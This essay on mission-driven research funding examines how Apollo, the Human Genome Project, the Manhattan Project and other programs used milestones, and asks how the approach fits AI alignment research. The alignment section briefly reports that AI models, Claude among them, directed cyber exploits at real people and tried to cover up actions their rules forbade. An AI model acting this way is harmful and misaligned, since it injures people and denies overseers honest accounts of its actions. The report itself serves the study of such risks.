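# Mission-driven research programs and the case for funding AI alignment by milestones

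## What is a mission-driven research program, and what does a milestone do in one?

In a mission-driven research program, sponsors name a practical goal, usually with a target year, and pay for the science and engineering they think will achieve it. The best-known cases are the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon, and the Human Genome Project, which worked out the sequence of human DNA. In curiosity-led funding, scientists propose the questions, a panel of experts scores the proposals, and the funder pays for the highest scorers and mostly leaves them to manage their own work. Governments, companies and charities now also fund research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and they have to decide how far such a young field can work toward target dates as a space program does.

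An agency can have a practical mission and still award many grants that follow the curiosity of the people who apply. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, justifies its budget by the promise of better health, but people have long fought over how it should spend the money, as Foray, Mowery and Nelson describe in *Public R&D and social challenges* (2012). Members of Congress and disease advocacy groups want it spent on promising treatments. Many biomedical researchers argue that finding a cure requires understanding the disease first, and the scientists who run the agency have traditionally sided with them.

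The clearer difference is who chooses the direction of the research. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) examines the method used by DARPA, the US defense research agency, and its imitators. A program director (called a program manager at DARPA) starts from a technology the agency wants and works backward to the research required. The director then picks projects on personal judgment, with or without outside reviews, and can still change a project after funding it. At the other extreme, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, funds "people, not projects" and lets its scientists choose their own direction.

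The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies, published a definition in *The design and implementation of mission-oriented innovation policies* (Larrue, 2021). The report defines such a policy as a coordinated package of measures that uses science and technology to meet well-defined objectives on a societal challenge within a set period. It sets out twelve criteria in three groups: strategic orientation (is the goal clear and widely backed?), coordination (do the ministries and agencies decide together?) and implementation (do the money, rules and evaluations fit the goal?). Two of the criteria bear directly on milestones and are in tension. "Intentionality" calls for specific goals with a clear timeline and milestones, while "flexibility" calls for the freedom to revise targets along the way. A funder who wants to meet both has to settle in advance who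 may change a milestone and on what grounds.

These criteria describe an ideal. Larrue found about 40 policies worldwide that came reasonably close to it, but few had goals with all the expected traits, such as being measurable and time-bound. Nobody had yet done an evaluation that could show whether the approach worked. The OECD, in the *Executive summary* of a 2025 stocktaking, counted more than 260 missions and noted that high expectations had created pressure for quick results. The definition is also stricter than everyday usage. Larrue excludes a research program that works on a scientific bottleneck but has no formal link to bringing its results to market, and the OECD has since said that a national strategy or a large cooperative program does not qualify on its own. A looser test works better for research funding, where a program needs only a practical goal, a date, and someone with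 the authority to steer toward them.

Even by the looser test, few programs have a goal as clearly defined as Apollo's. Foray and colleagues note that Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, each aimed at one technological capability and ended on reaching it. The government both funded the work and used the results. With a problem like climate change, many parties who funded none of the research decide whether to adopt its results, and new technologies have to compete with old ones that have powerful supporters. Foray and colleagues conclude that Manhattan and Apollo are the wrong models for most present challenges.

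Programs also have spillovers, which are effects on people, fields or industries outside the stated goal. American defense research helped aerospace, computer and electronics firms grow after 1945, although Foray and colleagues note that such benefits were never an important objective of the spending.

### Four meanings of "milestone"

People use the word "milestone" for four different things. The largest is the dated goal, the final result a program promises and the year it is due. President Kennedy set one in the 1962 speech that the Federation of American Scientists quotes in *The Science of Moonshots*, when he promised a landing on the Moon "in this decade".

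In the narrower and more useful sense, a milestone is a checkable intermediate result due at a set time. For example, starting in 2006, NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) program paid private firms to develop craft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. One of the milestones it agreed on with SpaceX was the first firing of the small Draco engine.

Missing a go/no-go milestone can end a project. Rocketplane Kistler, another COTS firm, missed two such milestones, a second round of private fundraising and the critical design review of its cargo module. NASA ended the agreement in 2007 (FlightGlobal) and opened a new competition for the remaining money (NASA 2007).

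Finally, a milestone can be a condition for payment. NASA paid SpaceX $10 million each time the company completed one of three agreed rounds of private financing. In a grant, the part that the funder holds back until a milestone is met is called a conditional tranche.

One event can fall under several of these headings. Rocketplane Kistler's fundraising round was a condition for payment and also turned out to be a go/no-go test. A technical target with no deadline is only a benchmark. ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's counterpart of DARPA, required applicants to one program to project a storage cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. A figure like that becomes a milestone when a team has to reach it by a set date.

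### What milestones are for

Funders use milestones to coordinate teams, expose failure early, release money and win political support. Kennedy presented the Moon landing itself as a means of coordination, a goal that would "organize and measure the best of our energies and skills". Coordination depends on stable dates, because the people who build a capsule need to know when the rocket will be ready, and a date that moves every few months is of little use to them.

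A milestone exposes failure only if the project could really fail it, it comes early enough that there is still money to save, and someone is willing to act on the result. Tony Tether, who ran DARPA from 2001 to 2008, relied more on go/no-go milestones than the directors of the 1990s had, and projects that missed them ended. In the 1960s and again in the 1990s, the agency had preferred to issue broad announcements and choose people it trusted to do good work, so even DARPA's practice has varied.

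A payment milestone only has to be clear enough for both sides to agree on whether the firm has met it, and payments must come often enough to keep the firm solvent. For political support, the best milestone is one that a legislator or taxpayer can understand immediately and would like to see. That gives a program's managers a reason to choose a safe milestone, which is the wrong choice for finding out early whether the project will fail.

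One milestone therefore rarely does all four jobs well. Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues' *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (2013) includes a payment schedule that illustrates this. SpaceX's original agreement had 22 milestones worth $278 million. The company earned $23.1 million for a project management plan and about $153 million, more than half of the total, for eight reviews of requirements and designs. Each of the three planned demonstration flights was worth $5 million.

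The schedule paid more than four times as much for a management plan as for a flight to orbit. These payments make better sense as a way to keep cash moving to a young company while it built its hardware than as a measure of each milestone's importance. Sixteen of the 22 milestones were listed before the first flight, so the company could have met most of them long before anyone knew whether the rocket worked.

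### Paying for results and paying for costs

A funder who pays by milestone promises a fixed sum for a result, whatever the result costs to produce. Under cost reimbursement, the funder covers the contractor's costs up to a ceiling and may add a fee, so people often call these contracts "cost-plus". When the work turns out harder than expected, the contractor absorbs the overrun under a fixed sum, while the funder pays most of it under reimbursement.

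Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), *Subpart 16.3* (2026), an agency may reimburse a contractor's costs only when it cannot define its requirements well enough to fix a price, or cannot estimate the costs accurately enough. Research and preliminary exploration are typical cases, because nobody knows how much effort the work will take. The drawback, according to the regulation, is that reimbursement gives the contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs".

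The regulation also lets a funder reimburse costs while tying part of the contractor's reward to a result. Under a "completion" contract, the contractor normally has to deliver a specified product, such as a final report that meets a stated research goal, to earn its full fee. Under a "term" contract, the contractor owes a stated level of effort for a stated time. Agencies must prefer the completion form whenever they can define the work, or specific milestones in it, well enough to estimate what finishing would take.

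Advocates of milestone payment think that agencies reimburse costs too readily. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, in *Milestones-based Funding for Department of Energy Demonstration Projects* (2021), argues that reimbursement leaves taxpayers with most of the risk, offers few points at which to stop a failing project and can reward slowness. For a new reactor, it suggests paying the company when it completes its design, when it completes its license application, when the regulator grants the license, and at further steps from construction to first operation. The alliance wants companies to propose these steps themselves because it thinks they know best which steps mark real progress. It is an advocacy group, and its proposal concerns demonstration projects. It describes cooperative agreements, the cost-sharing arrangement it criticizes, as designed for research and development.

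The record of fixed prices is mixed. Acquisition Talk's *NASA's administrator says cost-plus is a "plague"* (2022), a post on a procurement blog, compares two rockets. The Space Launch System, a cost-plus NASA rocket, had by then taken 11 years and $20 billion, while SpaceX built the Falcon 9 under milestone payments for a small fraction of the government's projected cost. The comparison is imperfect because the rockets differ greatly in size and purpose. The same post notes that the Defense Department was moving toward cost-plus just as NASA was trying to leave it, with the KC-46A, an aerial refueling tanker, as the standard example of fixed-price development gone wrong. Milestone payments also do not guarantee that work finishes on time. Lindenmoyer and colleagues credit them with giving COTS firms the strongest incentive to control cost and limit delay, but the GAO, which audits federal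 programs for Congress, testified in 2011 that both remaining firms were behind schedule and that the project had received another $300 million.

### The Heilmeier questions

How a funder pays matters less if nobody has decided what success would look like. To define success, DARPA uses eight questions that George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, drew up for proposed programs. According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency still relies on them. The proposer has to explain the aim without jargon, how people do the thing today and where current practice falls short, what is new in the approach and why it should succeed, who would care if it did, and what the risks, cost and duration are. The proposer also has to describe the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success.

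That last question turns a plan into milestones, because the proposer must name, before receiving any money, a test that the project could fail. It is easy to answer for a battery with a target price. Azoulay and colleagues argue that DARPA's way of working suits only missions with quantifiable goals and sub-goals whose progress can be tracked. Their counterexample is the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionize understanding of the human brain. Nobody has a practical measure of how well scientists understand the brain, so nobody can write a test of whether the project is on track.

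### Alignment research and its deadline

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The UK AI Security Institute says on the page for *The Alignment Project*, a fund of over £27 million, that today's methods of training and controlling AI are likely to be insufficient for future systems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and other systems have already directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions that their instructions or rules did not allow. Some alignment researchers change how developers train a system, and some look for mathematical guarantees about its behavior. Others work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, hoping to see what it is "thinking" when its written output does not show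 it.

Funders of this work care about time because they do not control how fast AI capabilities advance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that interpretability might succeed "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks the pace by the length of the software tasks that the best model completes about half the time, measured in hours of expert human work. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current estimate is that this length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate it grows about sevenfold in a year and some 360-fold over a three-year grant. Even specialists have misjudged the speed. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts only a month old felt much too conservative. METR's *February 2026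 progress report* adds that people could do most of its original test tasks in eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved from a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully to work that it expects to matter immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Developers can slow the pace, but funders can neither order a pause nor know how long it will last. On November 30, 2026, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

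## How did some programs meet their dates?

Of the four research programs that people most often cite as successes, only two met a calendar date set in advance. NASA landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, within the decade Kennedy had named, and the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, two years before the date its leaders had promised. The Manhattan Project had no fixed date because its leaders wanted a bomb before Germany had one. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's COVID-19 vaccine program, had vaccines authorized within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome but missed its own delivery target by a wide margin.

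### The Human Genome Project's three plans

A human genome is a chain of about 3 billion chemical units called bases, and sequencing it means working out their order. In the mid-1980s the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that this would take 100 years. He would have been about right if the technology had not improved, according to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, proposed spending $200 million a year for 10 to 15 years, about $3 billion at most. The committee expected the technology to improve greatly during that time. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and was leading the work at NIH, set the official start for 1990 and the finish for 2005.

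Nobody could sequence a whole human genome affordably in 1990, so the Human Genome Project's first five-year plan put off nearly all of the sequencing. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (NIH and Department of Energy, 1990) set a target of only 10 million bases of human DNA by 1995, about a third of 1% of the total. Most of the milestones were for maps and tools. A genetic map shows the order of markers along the chromosomes and how often parents pass neighboring markers on together. A physical map places landmarks at known distances in bases, which lets sequencers work out where each fragment belongs. The plan also set a price target of $0.50 per base.

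Making the maps first also had a political advantage, because they were useful long before the sequence existed. By 1993 researchers had used them to help find genes for Huntington's disease, fragile X syndrome and dozens of other conditions, according to the Department of Energy's *Revised 5-Year Research Goals of the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1993).

The project's leaders replaced the first plan two years before it ran out. Francis Collins had just succeeded Watson, and David Galas had run the Energy Department's share. In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, they explained that new kinds of marker and better automation had made bolder goals possible. They called for 80 million bases of finished DNA, from humans and other species together, by 1998. They warned that sequencing was still too slow to finish by 2005 unless sequencing technology alone received about $100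 million a year. Congress gave the project about $171 million in 1993, when it was projected to need $219 million.

From 1996, eight teams ran pilot projects to test ways of sequencing human DNA at scale. By early 1999 they had cut the cost to between 20 and 30 cents per base, according to *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran the project. The institute used the pilots as an entry test for its first large-scale awards. It considered only teams that had finished at least 15 million bases by December 1998, and gave three of them $81.6 million.

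The third plan was published in October 1998, when researchers had completed only about 6% of the human sequence. It moved the completion date to the end of 2003 and set two interim targets for the end of 2001: one third of the genome in finished form, and a "working draft" that, together with the finished part, covered at least 90%. The draft could contain gaps and had to be only 99% accurate. The planners also wanted capacity to reach 500 million finished bases a year, at no more than $0.25 each. Five months later, the leaders moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. They announced the draft in June 2000, slightly after the new deadline but 18 months ahead of the 2001 target.

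The table follows the main milestones through the three plans, with outcomes mostly from the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

| Milestone | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map, markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart | 1995 | 1-centimorgan map, September 1994 |
| Physical map, a landmark every 100,000 bases | 1995, later 1998 | 52,000 landmarks by October 1998, against a goal of 30,000 |
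| 600 research trainees a year | 1995 | Dropped in 1993 |
| 80 million bases sequenced, all species | 1998 | 291 million by October 1998 |
| Working draft of the human genome | End of 2001, later spring 2000 | June 2000 |
| 500 million bases a year at $0.25 or less | 2003 | Over 1.4 billion a year at under $0.09, November 2002 |
| Finished human sequence | 2005, later 2003 | April 2003 |

The project met its goals partly by revising them. The 1990 planners wanted the physical map by 1995, and the 1993 planners kept the same resolution but moved the deadline to 1998. They also dropped the training target, because universities could not train that many people in such a new mix of disciplines. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) claimed that the project had met or exceeded every goal so far, but that is true only of the goals that remained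 after the revisions.

The project's organization changed as well. In 1988 the National Research Council had opposed concentrating the work in a few large centers. Watson spread it among many universities, which also won the project support in Congress. But the final push relied on large centers, and Lambright (2002), in *Managing “Big Science”*, expected five centers to have done 85% of the sequencing by the end.

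The Human Genome Project cost the United States $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against an original estimate of about $3 billion, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). That figure covers the whole program, including work on mice, flies, ethics and software. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, had spent another $306 million by 2000. The project stayed within budget mainly because the price of sequencing fell much faster than its planners had assumed. They could not have counted on that in 1990, although their first plan funded research that helped lower the price.

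### What "complete" meant

A finished sequence could contain at most one error in 10,000 bases and had to run in long unbroken stretches. The methods of the 1990s could not handle parts of the genome where the same short pattern repeats thousands of times. Researchers copied pieces of human DNA inside bacteria before reading them, and many repetitive pieces did not copy reliably. Even when they did, a short fragment from the middle of a long repeat looked the same as its neighbors, so nobody could tell where it belonged.

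In a footnote, the 1998 planners defined "finished" as covering only the DNA that researchers could reliably copy and sequence with the technology of the time. This left out most of the centromeres, the regions that help pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. Goodman reports in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* that several of the project's advisers still worried that, without a more detailed definition, someone could declare the genome complete when 2003 arrived.

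The definition became stricter, but it also covered less of the genome. The project's final official goal was to sequence 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome at 99.99% accuracy, and the researchers sequenced 99% of that part. The draft's definition narrowed too, from a 1998 target of 90% of the genome to NHGRI's later description of the draft as covering 90% of the gene-containing part. Still, the finished sequence improved on the draft, with fewer than 400 gaps (341 according to Cole, McCann and colleagues (2008), *Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence*) compared with about 150,000. Powledge's *Human genome project complete* (April 2003) called the result "not completely complete".

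The missing 8% of the genome, nearly 200 million bases, took until 2022, when *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) filled it in for every chromosome except the Y. The team used two newer machines. One reads stretches of about 20,000 bases with an error rate of 0.1%, accurate enough to tell near-identical repeats apart. The other makes more mistakes but reads more than 100,000 bases at a time, enough to span many repeats. The new regions included all the centromeres, the short arms of five chromosomes, and 99 stretches that looked like protein-coding genes, out of nearly 20,000 in the whole genome.

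The narrower definition did little harm to researchers hunting disease genes, but it left those studying centromeres without the sequences they needed for two decades. I think the project's leaders chose well, because closing the remaining gaps required new inventions that nobody could have scheduled. NHGRI made the same point in 2003, when it left the gaps to individual research projects.

### The race with Celera

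In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced that a new company, Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for $300 million. The public project broke the genome into large pieces, mapped them, and sequenced each one. Celera planned to shred the whole genome at once and have computers reassemble it from the overlaps between fragments. In 1994 NIH had rejected a proposal from Venter's previous institute to use this method. A year later the institute used it to produce the first complete genome of a free-living organism, a bacterium.

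The public project announced its 2003 date four months after Venter's challenge, and many people in industry concluded that the challenge had caused it. Collins told Goodman that Celera had a "crystallizing effect" but that the public centers would have gone ahead anyway. The timing partly supports him, since the planning had taken a year and a half and so began well before Celera existed. The pilot projects had also already cut costs. Richard Gibbs, who ran one of the large centers, said that the project had been two years ahead of schedule for some time.

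The case for Celera's influence is stronger for the draft. Lambright describes a shift in 1998 to a crash program with an interim deadline, and the leaders brought that deadline forward again in March 1999. The five largest laboratories began meeting weekly and sharing their protocols. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* reported at the time that some researchers attributed the new date to the race. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology concludes that the project would probably not have finished as early without Celera.

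I think falling costs made the 2003 finish possible, and Celera mainly changed what the project did first. Celera also made Congress and the White House pay attention. The two efforts were never fully separate. The company that made both sides' automated sequencing machines had helped found Celera, and Celera's published genome relied heavily on the public project's data. In June 2000 President Clinton hosted both teams at the White House and declared a tie.

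### Apollo

When Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to a Moon landing, the United States had 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight, and NASA had not decided how to make the trip. Engineers were considering three options. A single enormous rocket could send a ship directly to the surface and back. Two smaller rockets could launch parts of a ship, which astronauts would join together in Earth orbit. Or one rocket could send two craft to the Moon, where the main ship would stay in orbit while a small lander went down and came back up.

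The last option, lunar-orbit rendezvous, saved a great deal of weight, because the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home never had to land. But it required two spacecraft to meet a quarter of a million miles from Earth, and no one had done that even in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, campaigned for this option for months. NASA chose it in July 1962 over the objections of Kennedy's science adviser. The choice let contractors start on the lander and gave NASA a new milestone, since pilots now had to prove that rendezvous worked. They did so in Earth orbit in December 1965, during the Gemini program.

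In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of crewed spaceflight, asked two experienced managers for a private assessment of the schedule, and they told him that a landing within the decade was unlikely at an acceptable risk. The rocket engineers planned to test the Saturn V one stage at a time, with dummy weights in place of the upper stages. Mueller ordered them to fly all three stages live, with a spacecraft on top, on the first launch. He thought step-by-step testing wasted rockets and time, because a flight with dummy stages doesn't test the real ones. But if a lower stage failed, everything above it would be lost. Wernher von Braun's team, which was building the rocket, had serious doubts but went along. The team also fired each stage on the ground before flight.

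The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. On the second, in April 1968, two engines shut down early during the climb, and the third stage failed to restart in orbit. NASA put astronauts on the third anyway, and landed on the Moon with the sixth.

A fire nearly wrecked Apollo's schedule. On January 27, 1967, it killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal, in a cabin full of pressurized pure oxygen with a hatch that opened inward. Investigators criticized the spacecraft's design, workmanship and quality control. NASA flew no crew for 20 months while it rebuilt the cabin, but work on the rocket continued. When the lander fell behind in 1968, managers changed the order of the missions and sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one. Apollo 11 landed five months before the deadline, and the program cost about $25 billion in the money of the time. At its peak in 1966, NASA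 received more than 4% of the federal budget.

### The wartime research office and the bomb

The Manhattan Project grew out of a civilian agency with a much broader mission. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, who ran the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee to apply science to military problems. A year later the committee became part of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts for radar, rockets, medicines and many other projects.

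*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the office set its priorities. Bush's first condition was that a project should help win the current war, so the atomic bomb ranked above advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars. In the weapons divisions, specialists drew up proposals with military officers, a committee voted on them every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests immediately.

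Under an OSRD contract, a contractor agreed to study a problem and submit a final report by a set date, and OSRD did not dictate the method. Contracts often ran for about six months, on the understanding that the office would extend them if the work was going well. Researchers usually started on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. OSRD therefore paid for research effort and reviewed it often, without making scientists promise a particular result. When nobody can predict the results of the work, I find this a more convincing use of dates than the payment schedules described earlier.

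A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium. By May 1942 the office was backing five ways of getting one or the other. Three separated uranium-235 by using centrifuges, using electromagnets or forcing a gas through a porous barrier. The other two made plutonium in reactors that slowed neutrons with either graphite or heavy water. Nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale. The scientists in charge proposed starting pilot plants for all five at once because they feared that Germany was also working on a bomb.

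If each route succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in three, pursuing five routes instead of one raises the chance of success from 33% to 87%. The formula overstates the odds for real programs, because their routes usually share some assumptions. All five of these routes would have been useless if a fast chain reaction had been impossible.

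The program dropped centrifuges by the spring of 1943 and heavy-water reactors soon after, and on May 1 OSRD handed its fission work to the Army. OSRD had spent $19 million on that work. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, most of it for factories, so exploring several routes in the laboratory was much cheaper than building several at full size.

Leaders kept changing the plan after that. In 1944 the Army added another separation method, thermal diffusion, and fed partly enriched uranium from one plant into the next, because no single method was producing enough enriched uranium. That summer, scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had designed, and the laboratory reorganized around a different design. Bush had told Roosevelt in early 1942 that a bomb might be ready in 1944. The first test took place on July 16, 1945, two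 months after Germany surrendered.

Parallel routes can also interfere with each other. OSRD's medical committee backed both penicillin grown from mold and a synthetic version. According to one history that Gross and Sampat cite, firms hesitated to build plants for the natural drug because a synthetic one might make the plants worthless. Monthly output of natural penicillin still reached nearly 650 billion units by June 1945, and the synthetic program closed.

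### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 and aimed to have 300 million COVID-19 vaccine doses by January 2021. The fastest vaccine development until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. Gross and Sampat note that Warp Speed's planners modeled the program on the Manhattan Project.

Operation Warp Speed's managers backed six vaccines, two of each of three types. Moderna and Pfizer used mRNA, genetic instructions that lead a person's own cells to make a protein from the virus. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca put the gene for that protein into a harmless virus. Novavax and Sanofi made the protein itself. All six targeted the coronavirus's spike protein, so they could all have failed if that was the wrong target, but years of work on related coronaviruses had suggested it was a good one.

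Most of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies normally take in sequence. The government paid to equip factories and make doses while the trials were still running, and accepted that it might have to throw the doses away. This made mistakes more expensive, but the test of whether a vaccine worked stayed as strict. The Food and Drug Administration wanted a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases in a large randomized trial. Moderna took government money for development, while Pfizer paid for its own research and accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if the vaccine won authorization.

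The regulator authorized the Pfizer vaccine on December 11, 2020 and Moderna's a week later, after trials in which each prevented about 95% of cases. But according to the GAO, companies had released only about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, roughly a fifth of the delivery goal. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a shot by then. Money could speed up a trial by paying for more sites and volunteers, but it could not quickly produce trained staff, scarce materials or local clinics. Of the other four vaccines, the US authorized Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in 2022, but never authorized AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's.

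### What the four had in common

All four programs started from existing science. Physicists had discovered fission before the war, and biologists had been sequencing DNA since the 1970s. James Conant, one of Bush's deputies, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. Where the engineering was uncertain, the bomb and vaccine programs paid for several routes. NASA could not afford to build three Moon ships, so it compared its options on paper and committed to one.

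Each program also had a test that outsiders could check. The astronauts came home, the bomb exploded, and the vaccinated group had fewer cases. The genome project is the closest of the four to alignment research because it had to write its own test, and its advisers argued over the wording.

The programs had large budgets, but the link between funding and meeting dates is less clear than people often assume. For years the genome project received less money than its planners had assumed, and it still finished early. Operation Warp Speed had about $18 billion by the end of 2020 but fell short of 300 million doses.

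Finally, these programs had leaders who could change the plan. Mueller could overrule the rocket engineers, Bush could redirect contracts within days, and Collins could reorder the genome project's work. They mostly changed methods and intermediate dates and kept the final goal. A program whose managers must defend every milestone to a legislature would struggle to make such changes.

### The programs people forget

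A list like this one suffers from survivorship bias because it draws lessons only from programs that succeeded. To know whether a feature helps, we also need to know how often programs with it failed. Lambright credits the genome project's success to a clear goal, a flexible organization, political support, competition and leadership. Each is plausible, but all five come from a single success, and plenty of failed programs had clear goals and strong leaders.

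The Soviet Union also tried to land people on the Moon. Like Mueller, its engineers flew their rocket, the N1, with all its stages live from the first launch. Unlike NASA's contractors, they never fired the complete first stage on the ground beforehand. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and Soviet officials hid the program until the late 1980s. Until then, anyone studying this way of testing rockets could have learned about the American success but little about the Soviet failures.

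The same thing happens inside successful programs. People remember OSRD for radar and penicillin more than for its search for a new malaria drug, in which researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds on animals. The best new drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war, and the troops relied on atabrine, which companies already sold before the war. The records also favor successes, and Gross and Sampat warn that much of OSRD's history comes from people who had run it and had their own views on postwar science policy to promote.

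These four programs show that a large research effort can meet an ambitious date. To estimate how likely that is, a funder also has to look at programs that had the money, talent and political backing and still fell short.

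## Why did other programs miss their dates?

Campaigners promised Americans a cure for cancer by 1976, the US government set a goal of preventing and treating Alzheimer's disease by 2025, and the founder of a European project promised to simulate a human brain by about 2020. None of them succeeded in time. When such a program misses its date, the likely causes are too little scientific knowledge, a goal with no agreed test, a bet on one favored approach, bad management, and too little money. Each program had several of these problems, so for each problem it helps to ask whether the program would have met its date without it.

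### The War on Cancer

The campaign for an American cancer program began outside research laboratories. Mary Lasker, a philanthropist whose husband had died of cancer, founded a Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer. In December 1969 it ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon that he could cure the disease, according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million and the kind of effort "that split the atom and took man to the moon", according to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*. He signed the Act that December and said Congress was now committed to paying whatever the conquest of cancer required.

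The 1976 date came from the program's promoters, and no official had to defend it. The most optimistic promoters had promised a cure in time for the country's bicentennial, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021). Thirty years later, an interviewer for the National Cancer Institute's *Hope and Promise Are Becoming More Real!* still described the Act's goal as a cure within five years.

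Scientists disagreed about whether a cure for cancer was near. *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2023) quotes both sides. Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, thought doctors lacked only the will, the money and the planning that had gone into the Moon landing. Sol Spiegelman, who ran a cancer research institute at Columbia University, compared an all-out push for a cure to attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity".

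The Act's planners were closer to Spiegelman's view. Benno Schmidt, who chaired the panel that drew up its framework, recalled in 1995 that "we didn't know what any of those things were", meaning cancer, Alzheimer's and the other diseases that NIH studied. The panel knew that effective treatments were unlikely without years of basic research, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* (2021), but the public heard a more hopeful message.

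One theory did offer a short path to a cure. Viruses cause some tumors in animals, and since the mid-1960s the National Cancer Institute had run a program to find viruses that cause cancer in people. If a few viruses caused most human cancers, vaccines might prevent them. Frank Rauscher, who directed the National Cancer Institute from 1972 to 1976, wrote in a statement for the Cancer History Project that the Act let the institute continue and expand this work.

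The program spent most of its money through contracts that its own managers awarded, without the outside review that ordinary grants went through. In 1974 a committee under Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist at Rockefeller University, reported that a small circle of scientists controlled the contracts and received some of them. It urged the institute to open the program to outsiders. Henrekson and colleagues repeat the charge, without giving a figure, that researchers hunting for viruses captured a large share of the cancer budget. Viruses turned out to cause a minority of human cancers, including nearly all cervical cancer. The search also helped scientists find oncogenes, genes that can make a cell cancerous.

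In 1975 Rauscher published a progress report titled *Cancer Program is Well Underway*. The same year Charles Edwards, a senior health official, wrote that the program rested on the "scientifically dubious" premise that enough money would conquer cancer as it had the Moon.

### What happened to cancer rates

In 1992, 68 scientists held a press conference to point out that the War on Cancer had not stopped cancer rates or deaths from rising. The death rate had peaked the year before, though nobody could have known that yet. By 2023 it had fallen 34% from the peak, which the American Cancer Society (2026) estimates has averted 4.8 million deaths. The society's *Cancer statistics, 2026* attributes the decline mainly to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

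Incidence, the rate of new diagnoses, is still rising for many common cancers, including breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer. The society expects about 2.1 million new cases and 626,000 deaths in the United States in 2026. It also reports that the share of patients who live at least five years after diagnosis has risen from 50% in the mid-1970s to 70%, which overstates the progress somewhat. If a scan finds a tumor three years earlier, the patient's recorded survival grows by three years even if the date of death doesn't change. The death rate, which doesn't have this problem, took 20 years after the Act to start falling.

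Critics say the program neglected prevention, and the role of smoking in the decline gives them some support. Henrekson and colleagues report that the National Cancer Institute's budget grew from $3.3 billion to $5.1 billion between 2000 and 2010, while the share for prevention fell from 11% to 7%. Prevention spending therefore stayed at about $360 million a year.

Lack of knowledge is enough to explain why nobody cured cancer by 1976. Researchers did not isolate a human oncogene until the early 1980s, and until then they knew little about what goes wrong inside a cancer cell. The goal also had no single test, because cancer is many diseases, and a cure for one usually does little for the rest. The focus on viruses and the neglect of prevention wasted money and perhaps lives, but a better-balanced program would have missed the date too. Money was not the obstacle, since the institute's annual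 budget more than tripled between 1971 and 1976.

### Alzheimer's disease by 2025

In late 2010 Congress passed a law requiring the US Department of Health and Human Services to write a national plan for Alzheimer's disease and update it every year. The department published the first plan in May 2012 with five goals, and only the first had a date: "Prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025". NIH led the research, according to the National Institute on Aging.

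This was a much more serious commitment than the bicentennial promise. An advisory council reviewed progress each year. According to Lamont and Okafor's *Approach for Updating National Plan 2026-2035*, the department's officials also had to hold regular research summits, update their priorities and draw up a timeline with milestones. But the goal did not specify how much a drug had to slow the disease, or in how many patients, to count as effective treatment.

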